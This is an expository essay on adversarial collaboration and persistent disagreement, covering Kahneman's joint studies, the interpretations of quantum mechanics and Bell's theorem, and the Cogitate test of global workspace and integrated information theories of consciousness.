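With Locke as mediator, the two compared their procedures, listed the differences that might matter, and designed four experiments to test them. The main cause was how the experimenters had assigned goals. Latham's experimenters had explained the reason for the goal, while Erez's had curtly told people what to do. An assigned goal with a reason worked about as well as one that people had helped to set, and a curt order worked less well.

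Both researchers had collected their data correctly, but they had asked whether participation helps without noticing that each was comparing it with something different. Once they noticed this, they could vary the instructions and see what happened.

### The conjunction effect

The dispute between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig ended less neatly. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Kahneman gave people a description of a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate deeply concerned with social justice. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call the error a conjunction effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to people judging probability by resemblance, since Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller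 more than a typical bank teller.

Later researchers found that the effect shrinks or vanishes if the question is about frequencies, for instance how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman replied that it persists if different groups of people estimate the two numbers, so that nobody can compare them. Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was causing the effect, because "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone who is either, just as a party for "friends and colleagues" is open to people who are only one of the two. He asked groups of 30 students in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. Their average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

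Kahneman thought that "who are" gave people too strong a hint. Hertwig therefore suggested another phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and Kahneman accepted it as a test. Kahneman predicted that it would produce a conjunction effect and Hertwig predicted that it would not, though they agreed that "who are" would produce none. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, gave different groups of American students different categories to estimate. The three experiments also varied the number of "filler" categories, such as high school teachers, that each student judged alongside the one of interest.

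| Average estimate per 100 women like Linda | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined to feminists by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

The first experiment had about 108 students in each group and supported Kahneman's prediction about "and are". It also showed that both men had been wrong about "who are". But a parallel question about James, an artistic dropout who might be a Republican, produced no conjunction effect with any wording. Hertwig suspected that the fillers had affected the results, so he removed them in his extra experiment. The effect then disappeared for "and are" and remained for "and", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman added more fillers and a ranking task in his,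 and the effect came back.

Both men now agreed that fillers lead people to compare categories, which makes the error more likely. They still disagreed about why. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively refuted Hertwig's hypothesis about the word "and", and that students who saw a single category had read it more carefully. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity mattered less in those two experiments, but thought it explained the second one's results well and could not yet be ruled out elsewhere.

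They also disagreed about the design of the experiments. Hertwig warned that comparing the answers of separate groups can lead to absurd conclusions, especially when the question is whether people reason consistently. In his Edge lecture, Kahneman admitted that he stubbornly preferred this design, and said that he accepted only experiments done his way as challenges to his theories. In the argument in steps, shifting from a question to the method for answering it is a philosopher's habit, but these experimental psychologists did it too.

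The research continued despite the slide. Kahneman proposed asking people directly, with a diagram, which meaning of "and" they had in mind, and other researchers could take up the dispute without either man's help. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the comparison of "and" with "and are" on 1,032 people. They found a conjunction effect for Linda and no support for the ambiguity hypothesis, which favours Kahneman. But they found no effect for James, which Kahneman's account does not obviously explain.

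### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 responses to an American survey and reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well past $200,000. He had used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed adults at random moments how they felt, and had collected about 1.7 million answers. In his data, each doubling of income went with roughly the same gain in average happiness.

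In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) describe how they reconciled the two findings, with Mellers again as the third party. Deaton took no part. The others began by agreeing that both studies had tried to measure the same thing and that Killingsworth had the better measure. They also agreed that the plateau was robust and that any adequate study ought to contain it, so they had to look for a plateau in data whose average showed none.

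They guessed that happiness plateaued only among an unhappy minority. More money might relieve these people's misery only up to a point, while everyone else's happiness continued to rise. After adjusting for inflation, they expected the plateau to begin at about $100,000. Killingsworth had originally compared average happiness at different incomes. Now they ranked the people in each income band from least to most happy and compared those who held the same rank in different bands.

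| Rank in happiness | Slope of happiness on log income, up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

For the least happy 15% or so, any rise in happiness with income above $100,000 was too small to distinguish from zero. For the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which nobody had expected. The two patterns partly offset each other in the average, so Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

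Kahneman and Deaton had overstated the plateau because they asked yes-or-no questions about feelings such as enjoyment on the previous day. People with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the survey could hardly separate the fairly happy from the very happy. It really measured unhappiness, and Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that Kahneman and Deaton might have drawn the right conclusion if they had labelled it that way.

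The effect is small. The correlation between income and happiness was 0.09, and the typical person on $250,000 scored only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person on $15,000. The project also departed from the protocol, because Killingsworth analysed his own existing data instead of collecting new data. People who search existing data have more freedom to find a pattern that suits them than people who must wait for an experiment. However, the researchers had used the earlier study to specify where the plateau should begin, and it did begin there. They admit that such a close match took luck.

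### What the collaborators shared

In all three disputes the opponents disagreed about something they could measure and accepted the same measurements as data. This was enough to start a joint project, but it did not guarantee a shared conclusion. Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on measures, recorded their predictions and had an arbiter, but still drew different conclusions from the same table of numbers.

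The other two projects also had a hypothesis that explained why each side had obtained its result. Latham and Erez had given different instructions, and Kahneman and Killingsworth had in effect measured different parts of the population's happiness. Nobody had to disown any data, which must have made agreement easier. But such a hypothesis is available only when both findings are sound. If one side's result had been a fluke, that side would have had to concede.

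Opponents can sometimes find such a hypothesis without running an experiment. Gary Klein admired the intuitions of experienced professionals, while Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong. Both could point to real cases, so they set out to identify when expert intuition deserves trust. They agreed on three conditions, but it took them six or seven years, and colleagues on both sides objected to the project. Kahneman says that they still differed in their basic beliefs and even in their humor, with Klein enjoying stupid mistakes caused by bureaucratic rules and Kahneman enjoying the failures of smug experts. Their collaboration is probably a closer model for philosophers than the Linda experiments, although they could draw on decades of research by other people.

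### What participants say about it

These projects are well known partly because their results were interesting. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted all 87 participants in 18 projects to find out how such work usually goes, and heard from the 29 scholars mentioned earlier. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, mainly because they had to argue over definitions and methods before they could start. One was anxious about facing a far more accomplished opponent. But serious conflict was rare, and nobody thought the resulting research was worse than their other work. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, although nine of these would want the right partner or question.

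About 34% of participants said that at least one side had changed its beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. No participant said that the results had favoured the opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues did not know of any adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

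This may reflect mixed results. An arbiter who had overseen several projects said that nobody had entirely changed their mind, but that the evidence had not justified doing so. Participants may also be good at explaining away results that count against their theories, or people with weak theories may be reluctant to sign up. The survey relied on participants' later accounts of themselves, so it cannot separate these explanations. Isch and colleagues also wrote to the members of one project that had given up on a joint article, but none replied.

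Kahneman came to think, however, that onlookers can see when a theory survives only because its defenders make excuses for it, even if its author never sees this. His example is behavioural priming, which includes the claim that people walk more slowly after being made to think about old age. Its defenders never conceded after others failed to replicate their results, but he says that graduate students now know better than to stake a career on it. If so, psychology can converge even while the original opponents still disagree. Whether philosophy can do the same depends on whether its onlookers agree about what counts as an excuse.

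### Where the method is needed most

Philip Tetlock, one of the most persistent advocates of adversarial collaboration, has warned that it is least feasible where it is most needed. It works best for respectful opponents who have testable theories and agree on how to test them, but they might have settled their dispute anyway. It is least feasible when the camps lack agreed criteria for giving up a view, disagree about methods, and have political allies who treat any concession as weakness. He expects it to help most in a "murky middle", where conditions are poor but not hopeless.

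His own example is the dispute over unconscious prejudice. Some psychologists hold that tests of reaction time reveal biases that lead managers to discriminate without knowing it. Sceptics reply that the tests may pick up something more innocent, such as familiarity with a stereotype, and that laboratory results may not carry over to real workplaces. Tetlock and Mitchell, in *Unconscious Prejudice and Accountability Systems*, considered the dispute irresolvable at the time because there were too few data that both camps regarded as informative. Believers could dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the test was too crude, and sceptics by saying the experiment was too artificial, so this empirical dispute was open to almost the same complaint that is made against philosophy.

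They nevertheless proposed adversarial collaboration as the remedy. Tetlock, Mitchell and Murray (2008), in *The Challenge of Debiasing Personnel Decisions*, imagine asking each camp for numerical predictions. Believers might predict that managers who don't have to justify their decisions will rate black candidates 1.2 standard deviations below equally qualified white ones, and sceptics that the gap will be 0.2. If managers must justify their decisions, believers might expect the gap to fall only to 0.8, and sceptics might expect it to reverse slightly. The two camps, which had seemed to disagree about everything, would then have a study whose result could count against one of them.

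Tetlock and Mitchell also calculate how far the loser should move, using Bayes's rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that a sceptic is 80% confident in her view, which is odds of 4 to 1. She agrees beforehand that a certain result would be four times as likely if she were wrong. If that result comes in, her odds fall to 4 × 1/4 = 1, so her confidence should drop to 50%. A second result of the same strength should lower it to 20%. If she were free to invent excuses afterwards, she could stay near 80%. The calculation requires an estimate she will stand by of how much likelier the result would be if she were wrong, and Kahneman's experience with Treisman suggests that this is hard to get.

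The Adversarial Collaboration Project has taken on politically charged questions of this sort. By the summer of 2022 it had ten studies under way, each with three to ten researchers. Cory Clark, who helped to lead the project, told Times Higher Education about a study of whether conservatives are more closed-minded than liberals. When a more conservative researcher joined liberal colleagues, the team realised that the usual questionnaires were slanted against conservatives and thoroughly revised the design. The opponents were thus able to build the agreed measure they had lacked at the start.

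Psychologists who disagree about unconscious prejudice have also worked together. Tetlock's CV of October 2025 lists a forthcoming adversarial collaboration, with Mitchell among its 13 authors, on whether indirect measures of racial attitudes are related to discrimination. So a lack of shared data can be temporary, even in a dispute this bitter.

Tetlock and Mitchell identified a second obstacle that more data would not remove. People who accept the same estimate of prejudice may still disagree about how much evidence should count as proof, because they disagree about whether it is worse to hold an innocent employer liable or to let a guilty one off. Tetlock and Mitchell proposed that each camp state in advance how confident it would need to be before changing its policy. An extremist who demanded near certainty would then have to say openly how many mistakes of the other kind she would accept.

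## Quantum mechanics, where physicists share the data and still disagree

Kahneman and Hertwig drew different conclusions from one small table of averages, and more data might have led them to agree. Physicists share a century of experiments on quantum mechanics and use the same equations to make the same extremely accurate predictions, but they still disagree about what the equations describe. Their disagreement shows that shared data isn't always enough to settle a dispute.

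### The measurement problem

Quantum mechanics is the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms. Physicists represent the state of a particle by a wavefunction, a mathematical expression that gives the probability of each possible measurement result. Suppose a photon, a particle of light, reaches a filter that either lets it through or turns it aside. If the photon is polarised at 30° to the filter's axis, its wavefunction has the value cos 30°, about 0.87, for passing through and 0.5 for being turned aside. Squaring these values gives probabilities of 75% and 25%. All physicists predict these figures, and experiments confirm them.

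Until something detects the photon, physicists describe it as being in a superposition, a combination of having passed and having turned aside. Until then, its wavefunction changes smoothly and deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation. But a detector only finds the photon on one path. Physicists then calculate with a new wavefunction that contains only that result, and they call this change a collapse.

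A detector is made of atoms, though, and atoms should obey Schrödinger's equation too. If physicists apply the equation to the photon and the detector together, they get a superposition of a detector that has clicked and one that has not, which nobody has ever seen. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has put the problem as a conflict between three claims:

1. The wavefunction is a complete description of a system.
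2. The wavefunction always changes according to Schrödinger's equation.
3. Each measurement has a single result.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. This conflict is the measurement problem, and the main interpretations of quantum mechanics differ over which claim to give up.

### Four accounts of what happens

The Copenhagen interpretation comes from the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg in the 1920s, although the two disagreed on some points. On this view, a particle has no definite properties until somebody measures it, and classical physics describes the measuring equipment. Schrödinger's equation therefore does not apply during a measurement. Critics object that nobody has explained exactly what counts as a measurement.

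In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that a measurement has more than one result. In his many-worlds interpretation, the wavefunction branches and never collapses, so the detector clicks in one world and stays silent in another, and each world contains a copy of the observer. Defenders have to explain what a 75% chance of the photon passing means if both results are certain to happen.

Pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie suggested in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, gives up the idea that the wavefunction describes a system completely. Particles always have definite positions, and the wavefunction guides them like a wave carrying a cork. Results look random only because nobody can know exactly where each particle started.

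Collapse theorists change Schrödinger's equation so that wavefunctions occasionally collapse by themselves. In the best-known version, a single particle's wavefunction does this about once in 300 million years. A detector contains so many particles that one collapses almost at once, which makes the rest collapse too.

The first three approaches predict the same results for every experiment anyone can now perform, but collapse theories predict that a large object in a superposition should drop out of it even when nothing disturbs it. Physicists can test this by putting larger and larger objects into superpositions, and so far they have found no sign of such collapses. In principle, an experimenter could also test whether measurements cause collapse by reversing a whole measurement, including the memory of the person who made it, but nobody is close to doing that.

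In 2025, a group of physicists argued that pilot-wave theory gives the wrong speed for particles tunnelling through a barrier. Its defenders can reply that the theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics for whatever detectors record, so a result that fits those predictions cannot refute it.

### What physicists believe

In 2025 the journal Nature emailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published work involving quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a centenary meeting on the German island of Heligoland to take part. Gibney reports in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (2025) that 1,101 people answered, most of them physicists. That is only about 7% of those contacted, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

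| Approach | Claim it gives up | Predictions | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The equation always applies | Standard | 36% |
| Many worlds | Measurements have single results | Standard | 15% |
| Pilot wave | The wavefunction is complete | Standard | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The equation always applies | Slightly different | 4% |

Another 17% chose epistemic approaches, in which the wavefunction represents information rather than a physical thing. The rest favoured less common views, wrote in their own answer or chose none.

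Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, a useful tool, or just the best they knew of. Some who chose the same interpretation also disagreed about what it meant. Among Copenhagen's supporters, 29% thought the wavefunction represents something real, and 63% thought it is only information about probabilities.

In a larger survey with similar results, 35.7% of 1,675 respondents chose Copenhagen and 11% chose many worlds (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, *Big Mysteries Survey*, 2026). In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 59% of philosophers favoured compatibilism about free will. Physicists had more answers to choose from, which spreads the votes, but on these figures philosophers agree more about free will than physicists do about what quantum mechanics means.

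Perhaps most physicists have not thought much about it. Renato Renner, a theorist in Zurich, took the inconsistent answers as a sign that many researchers use the theory without engaging deeply with its meaning. But specialists disagree too. Only 20% of respondents who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose Copenhagen. *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025) compares polls going back to 1997. Copenhagen was the favourite at a specialist conference in Austria in 2011. At another in Germany, reported in 2013, 63% preferred pilot-wave theory and 4% Copenhagen, which the pollsters attributed to who had been invited. These polls were small, with 30 to 149 respondents each, but they give no sign that physicists are converging in Chalmers's sense.

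### How Bell made a philosophical question testable

The dispute between Bohr and Einstein once looked just as hopeless. Bohr held that an unmeasured particle has no definite properties. Einstein thought it does have them and that quantum mechanics leaves them out.

In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that the wavefunction is incomplete, using entangled particles, which share a single wavefunction however far apart they are. In a simplified version of their argument, two entangled photons travel to distant filters set at the same angle, and either both pass or both turn aside. Anyone who measures one photon can therefore predict with certainty whether the other will pass. If measuring the first cannot affect the second, the second must have had a property all along that determined its result. The wavefunction does not include that property, so it is incomplete.

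Bohr rejected the argument, and nobody knew of an experiment that would favour either man. In 1954 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli compared Einstein's question to the old one about how many angels can sit on the point of a needle.

Physicists use the term "hidden variables" for answers that particles carry with them, and call a theory local if nothing done to one particle can instantly affect a distant one. In *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, Bell (1964) pointed out that a local hidden-variable theory can easily reproduce the cases people usually discussed, such as perfect agreement between aligned filters. In effect, people had been arguing about cases where the two views predict the same results. Bell proved that when the filters are at different angles, no local hidden-variable theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics.

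In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt put the theorem into a form suitable for the laboratory, known by their initials as CHSH. One experimenter sets a filter to angle a or a′, and a distant colleague sets another to b or b′. A photon scores +1 if it passes and −1 if it turns aside. E(a, b) is the average product of the two scores at settings a and b, so it is +1 if the photons always agree and −1 if they never do. The experimenters then calculate:

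S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′)

Suppose each pair of photons carries predetermined results for every setting. Let A and A′ be the first photon's scores at its two settings, and B and B′ the second photon's. The pair then contributes A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′) to S. If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. Every pair therefore contributes 2 or −2, so the average cannot exceed 2. The limit also holds if the hidden variables fix only the probability of each result.

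In quantum mechanics, E is cos 2θ for suitably entangled photons, where θ is the angle between the filters. The experimenters can choose settings so that the filters are 22.5° apart in three of the four combinations and 67.5° apart in the fourth. The first three averages are then about 0.71 and the fourth is about −0.71. This makes S equal to 2√2, or about 2.83, which is the most quantum mechanics allows.

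Bell's paper drew little attention at first, receiving fewer than a dozen citations in six years, according to APS's *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* describes the experiments that followed. In 1972 Stuart Freedman and Clauser found that photons exceeded Bell's limit, as quantum mechanics predicted, although Clauser had hoped for the opposite. The next year Holt and Francis Pipkin, using mercury vapour, found that photons stayed within it. Clauser repeated their experiment, got the result quantum mechanics predicted, and suggested that stress in the glass bulb had distorted Holt and Pipkin's result.

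Two loopholes remained. The equipment on one side might have sent a signal to the other, or the detectors, which missed most of the photons, might have caught an unrepresentative sample. In 1998 a team in Innsbruck placed the two sides 400 metres apart and changed the settings too quickly for light to cross between them. They measured S as 2.73, give or take 0.02. In 2015 three teams each closed both loopholes in a single experiment, and in 2022 Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared a Nobel prize for their work on such tests.

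### What the experiments left open

The experiments ruled out ordinary local theories as an explanation of quantum mechanics, meaning theories in which particles leave a common source with properties that determine their measurement results. Shimony called this kind of work "experimental metaphysics". But the experiments did not fully vindicate Bohr. Pilot-wave theory also has hidden variables, and it remains viable because it is nonlocal, so the setting of one filter can instantly affect a distant particle.

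Physicists derive the limit from several assumptions, most of which they would normally leave unstated. At least one must be false, and different camps reject different ones.

| Assumption | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Each measurement has one result | Many-worlds theorists |
| No influence travels faster than light | Pilot-wave theorists |
| Events that are correlated, but do not affect each other, have a common cause that explains the correlation | Many collapse theorists |
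| The choice of settings is independent of the state of the particles | Superdeterminists, and those who think causes can work backwards in time |

Superdeterminists hold that something in the past fixed both the particles' states and the settings the experimenters would choose. To make this harder to believe, one team in 2015 chose settings using a mixture that included digits of pi and data from *Doctor Who* and *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*. Another team later used light from distant quasars. Neither experiment can refute superdeterminism, because its defenders can always place the common cause earlier. Shimony, Horne and Clauser objected that anyone who takes such suspicions seriously would have to dismiss the results of every experiment. A few physicists reject this methodological objection. Bell thought superdeterminism unlikely, but said he would not refuse to listen if somebody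 produced such a theory.

Physicists even disagree about what Bell proved. Many say that he ruled out "local realism", and conclude that they can keep locality by denying that particles have properties before anyone measures them. In *What Bell Did*, Maudlin (2014) considers this a widespread misunderstanding. He and some others argue that the proof does not depend on any special assumption of realism that physicists could drop to save locality. Both sides accept the mathematics and the measurements, but disagree about what follows from them.

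### Choosing between theories that fit the data

Philosophers say that data underdetermine a choice between theories when several theories fit the data equally well. In quantum mechanics, pilot-wave theory and many worlds fit the evidence as well as their rivals do, and both have respected defenders. Chalmers answers the Duhem-Quine thesis by saying that scientists treat patched-up theories as untenable, but that answer does not work for quantum mechanics.

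Scientists in this position have to appeal to something besides fit with the data. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in the 1970s that they agree a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. But two scientists who share these criteria can still choose different theories, because they may interpret or weigh them differently. Kuhn's example was the choice between Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre of the planetary system, and Ptolemy, who put the earth there. Copernicus's system was at first no more accurate. It was simpler in that it needed fewer circles to explain roughly how the planets move, but calculating their positions took no less work.

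Quantum physicists face similar choices. The many-worlds interpretation has the simplest equations but posits an enormous number of worlds. Pilot-wave theory posits only one world, but it needs an extra equation and is hard to reconcile with relativity. People who work on quantum foundations told Nature that choosing an interpretation means choosing what to sacrifice, and Renner called the choice "a very deeply emotional thing". At the Austrian conference in 2011, 58% of participants said that personal philosophical prejudice plays a large role in which interpretation people choose.

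Kuhn did not think this made scientists irrational. If everyone had to weigh the virtues the same way, nobody would work on a new theory until it had already outperformed the old one. But a shared list of virtues is not a neutral way to settle a dispute if each side can apply it and reach a different conclusion.

### A dispute about how to model money

Disagreements of this kind also occur over questions that have little to do with the nature of reality. Weinberger and Bradley (2020) describe several in *Making Sense of Non-Factual Disagreement in Science*, including one between economists and physicists who study economies. In some of the physicists' models, people exchange a fixed total amount of money at random, much as colliding gas molecules exchange energy. The resulting distributions of wealth resemble real ones in some respects.

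Economists object that the total amount of money changes in a real economy, because economies grow and banks extend credit. The physicists know this, but they treat the total as fixed because it lets them use powerful mathematics, and they think the details of individual behaviour matter little to the overall pattern. Many economists think a model without growth, credit or people who make decisions no longer describes an economy. The two sides disagree about which simplifications a good model may contain, and neither has made a factual mistake that the other could correct. Weinberger and Bradley doubt that anyone can yet prove either side right.

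Weinberger and Bradley warn against concluding that the two sides hold rival philosophies of explanation, because scientists may produce such philosophies to defend a position they already hold for practical reasons. In stem-cell biology, for example, experimenters largely ignored a group of mathematical modellers. One philosopher traced this to different views of explanation, but Weinberger and Bradley suspect that the experimenters could not see how the models would help them. In that case, a useful prediction might do more to bring the groups together than a theory of explanation. The same could be true of some philosophers who seem to disagree about the nature of philosophy.

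### Whether these are really scientific disputes

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers considers the objection that science has intractable disputes too. He replies that the interpretation of quantum mechanics is a philosophical question that arises within physics, and that scientists have converged on the many other big questions in the hard sciences that are not philosophical. He adds that having to look to the philosophical parts of physics for examples reinforces the contrast between philosophy and science.

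This reply successfully defends his comparison, because physicists have settled a great many questions since 1900 and one exception hardly changes the total. But the reply would be circular if a question counted as philosophical just because physicists had failed to settle it. A fairer test is whether anyone knows of evidence that would favour one answer over another. By this test, the dispute between Einstein and Bohr was philosophical in 1935, and an important part of it had become scientific by 1972. Pauli, who was as well placed as anyone to judge, did not foresee this change. So a question can be philosophical at one time and still be answerable in principle.

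The quantum case also complicates the claim that philosophers disagree because they share too little evidence. Physicists share almost all their evidence and still disagree, so philosophers might too, even if they had far more evidence in common. Bell transformed the dispute without any new data. He used only argument and some fairly short mathematics to work out a consequence of Einstein's view that nobody had noticed, and the experiments came later. Philosophers can also look for unnoticed consequences of their opponents' views, though they may not often find one that an experiment can test.

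In Nature's survey, 58% of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the viable approaches. A many-worlds theorist and a collapse theorist could agree today on an experiment that might count against one of their theories. But a many-worlds theorist currently has no such experiment to propose to a pilot-wave theorist, so the two would have to argue about simplicity, relativity and what a physical theory ought to explain.

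## The joint test of two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists with rival theories of consciousness can agree on an experiment more easily than many-worlds and pilot-wave theorists can, because two of the leading theories tie consciousness to different parts of the brain. But they also want to explain why brain activity comes with experience at all, a question philosophers were arguing about long before anyone could record brain activity. Supporters of the two theories have tested them in an unusually large adversarial collaboration, which makes their dispute a good case for seeing how much an agreed experiment can settle.

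### The two theories

Global neuronal workspace theory, developed chiefly by the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, holds that the brain does most of its work unconsciously, in regions that specialise in faces, sounds, movements and so on. A piece of information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it across a network linking these regions, so that the person can use it in speech, memory and decisions. Dehaene calls this amplification "ignition". The network covers several areas, but the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a special role.

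Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, starts from experience instead. Tononi takes a few features to be true of every experience and calls them axioms. One is that experience is unified, so someone looking at a red ball experiences its redness and roundness together. From the axioms, he infers that a physical system can be conscious only if its parts affect one another so thoroughly that dividing the system would lose something. A number called phi measures how much would be lost. A system is conscious if its phi is higher than that of any system it overlaps with, whether or not it does anything useful. Tononi and his colleagues expect phi to peak towards the back of the cortex, where neurons form a dense grid of local connections.

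Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) compares this split between front and back to an old philosophical disagreement. Descartes tied consciousness to thinking, but a meditating yogi seems to be conscious without thinking.

### How the two sides agreed on a test

The collaboration, called Cogitate, was the first of a series that the Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded to test theories of consciousness. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who were committed to neither theory, led it. Dehaene represented the workspace side, and Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented integrated information theory. All four, along with David Chalmers, signed the published plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023).

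The core idea of each theory is hard to test directly. As Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the collaborators therefore tested what each theory implies about the brain. They preregistered three predictions, together with criteria for passing and failing and an interpretation of each possible outcome. The theories' advocates then stood aside while neutral researchers collected and analysed the data, using at least two laboratories for each of three recording methods:

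- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (120 people) tracks changes in blood flow. It locates activity well but is slow.
- Magnetoencephalography (102 people) picks up the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It is fast, but signals from one region can seem to come from another.
- Intracranial recording (34 people) uses electrodes that surgeons have already placed inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. It is fast and precise, but it covers only the places where the patient has electrodes.

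The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, which appeared in three orientations and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to press a button when they saw a target, such as one specific face. In each block of trials, half of the pictures belonged to categories that were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could separate seeing a picture from responding to it.

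Many earlier experiments had compared pictures people noticed with pictures they missed. In this one, everyone saw every picture clearly, so neither side could blame a failure on a faint signal. For the first two methods, the researchers used a third of the data to refine their analysis and kept the rest for the test.

### Which predictions held

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
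|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about what a person sees? | At the back, with nothing added by the front. This held. | In the prefrontal cortex too. This held for the category of the picture and mostly failed for its orientation. |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. This held for category and failed for orientation. | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it goes. The second ignition was missing. |
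| Which regions synchronise? | Regions at the back, for as long as the experience lasts. This failed. | The prefrontal cortex and regions further back, briefly. This failed on the preregistered measure and held on an exploratory one. |

To answer the first question, the researchers trained a program to work out from brain activity what a person was looking at. Using intracranial recordings, it could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time from the back of the brain and about 70% of the time from the prefrontal cortex, where guessing would give 50%. It could also tell which way a face was pointing from activity at the back. From the prefrontal cortex, it could do this only with magnetic recordings and barely better than chance, and the signal it used may have leaked from elsewhere. Yet participants saw which way the faces pointed. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a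 person is conscious of, it should have carried this information too.

Adding prefrontal recordings to those from the back of the brain did not make the program more accurate. This result agreed with both theories, because workspace theorists hold that the prefrontal cortex passes information on without adding to it.

The most serious problem for global workspace theory is the missing second ignition. When a picture disappears, the person's experience changes to one of a blank screen, so the workspace should update. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 registered a response when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The same analysis found such pairs at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect them. Two independent studies with similar methods had obtained comparable results.

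Integrated information theory did slightly better on duration. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, but this was enough to pass. The failure on synchrony was more damaging. Ferrante and colleagues point out that many theories place consciousness at the back of the brain, and some of them may share the prediction about duration, but the prediction about synchrony is more distinctive of integrated information theory.

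The passes are also weaker evidence than the failures because participants were conscious of every picture. A region that carries information about a picture might only be processing it, without contributing to the experience. If a theory predicts that a region will carry the information and it doesn't, that result is harder to explain away.

### How the advocates responded

The consortium gave each side space to interpret the results. Boly, Koch and Tononi wrote that the findings supported their claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. But every participant had a working prefrontal cortex, so the study could not show that anyone would be conscious without one.

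They accepted that the synchrony prediction had not held and offered several explanations. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The final analysis had relaxed a preregistered rule about which electrodes to include. The synchrony might also occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The shortage of electrodes is a reasonable excuse, and Ferrante and colleagues mention it too. The suggestion about frequency changes the theory's prediction and needs its own test.

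Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* that several of the analyses confirmed key predictions, including an ignition 200 to 800 milliseconds after a picture appeared, however long it stayed on the screen. Ferrante and colleagues give a narrower window for this prediction, from 300 to 500 milliseconds. The main problem was the surprising lack of a similar burst when the picture disappeared, rather than the brief burst when it appeared.

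Both sides had found reasons to discount the results that counted against them, much as Kahneman and Treisman used to do. The agreement they had signed specified what would count as a failed prediction, but not how much a failure should lower confidence in the theory. A workspace theorist could count the missing ignition as a failure and still think her theory nearly as likely as before. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal way of combining results that accounts for how central each prediction is, and Tetlock and Mitchell's calculation would be a starting point.

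### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium first announced its results in June 2023. In September, 124 scholars signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. The New York Times (2025) reports two of their complaints. They said the theory seems to imply that any system that integrates information is conscious, perhaps even a plant. They also said the publicity about the experiment was misleading, because the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Hakwan Lau and his fellow critics wrote that researchers have a duty to protect the public from "scientific misinformation".

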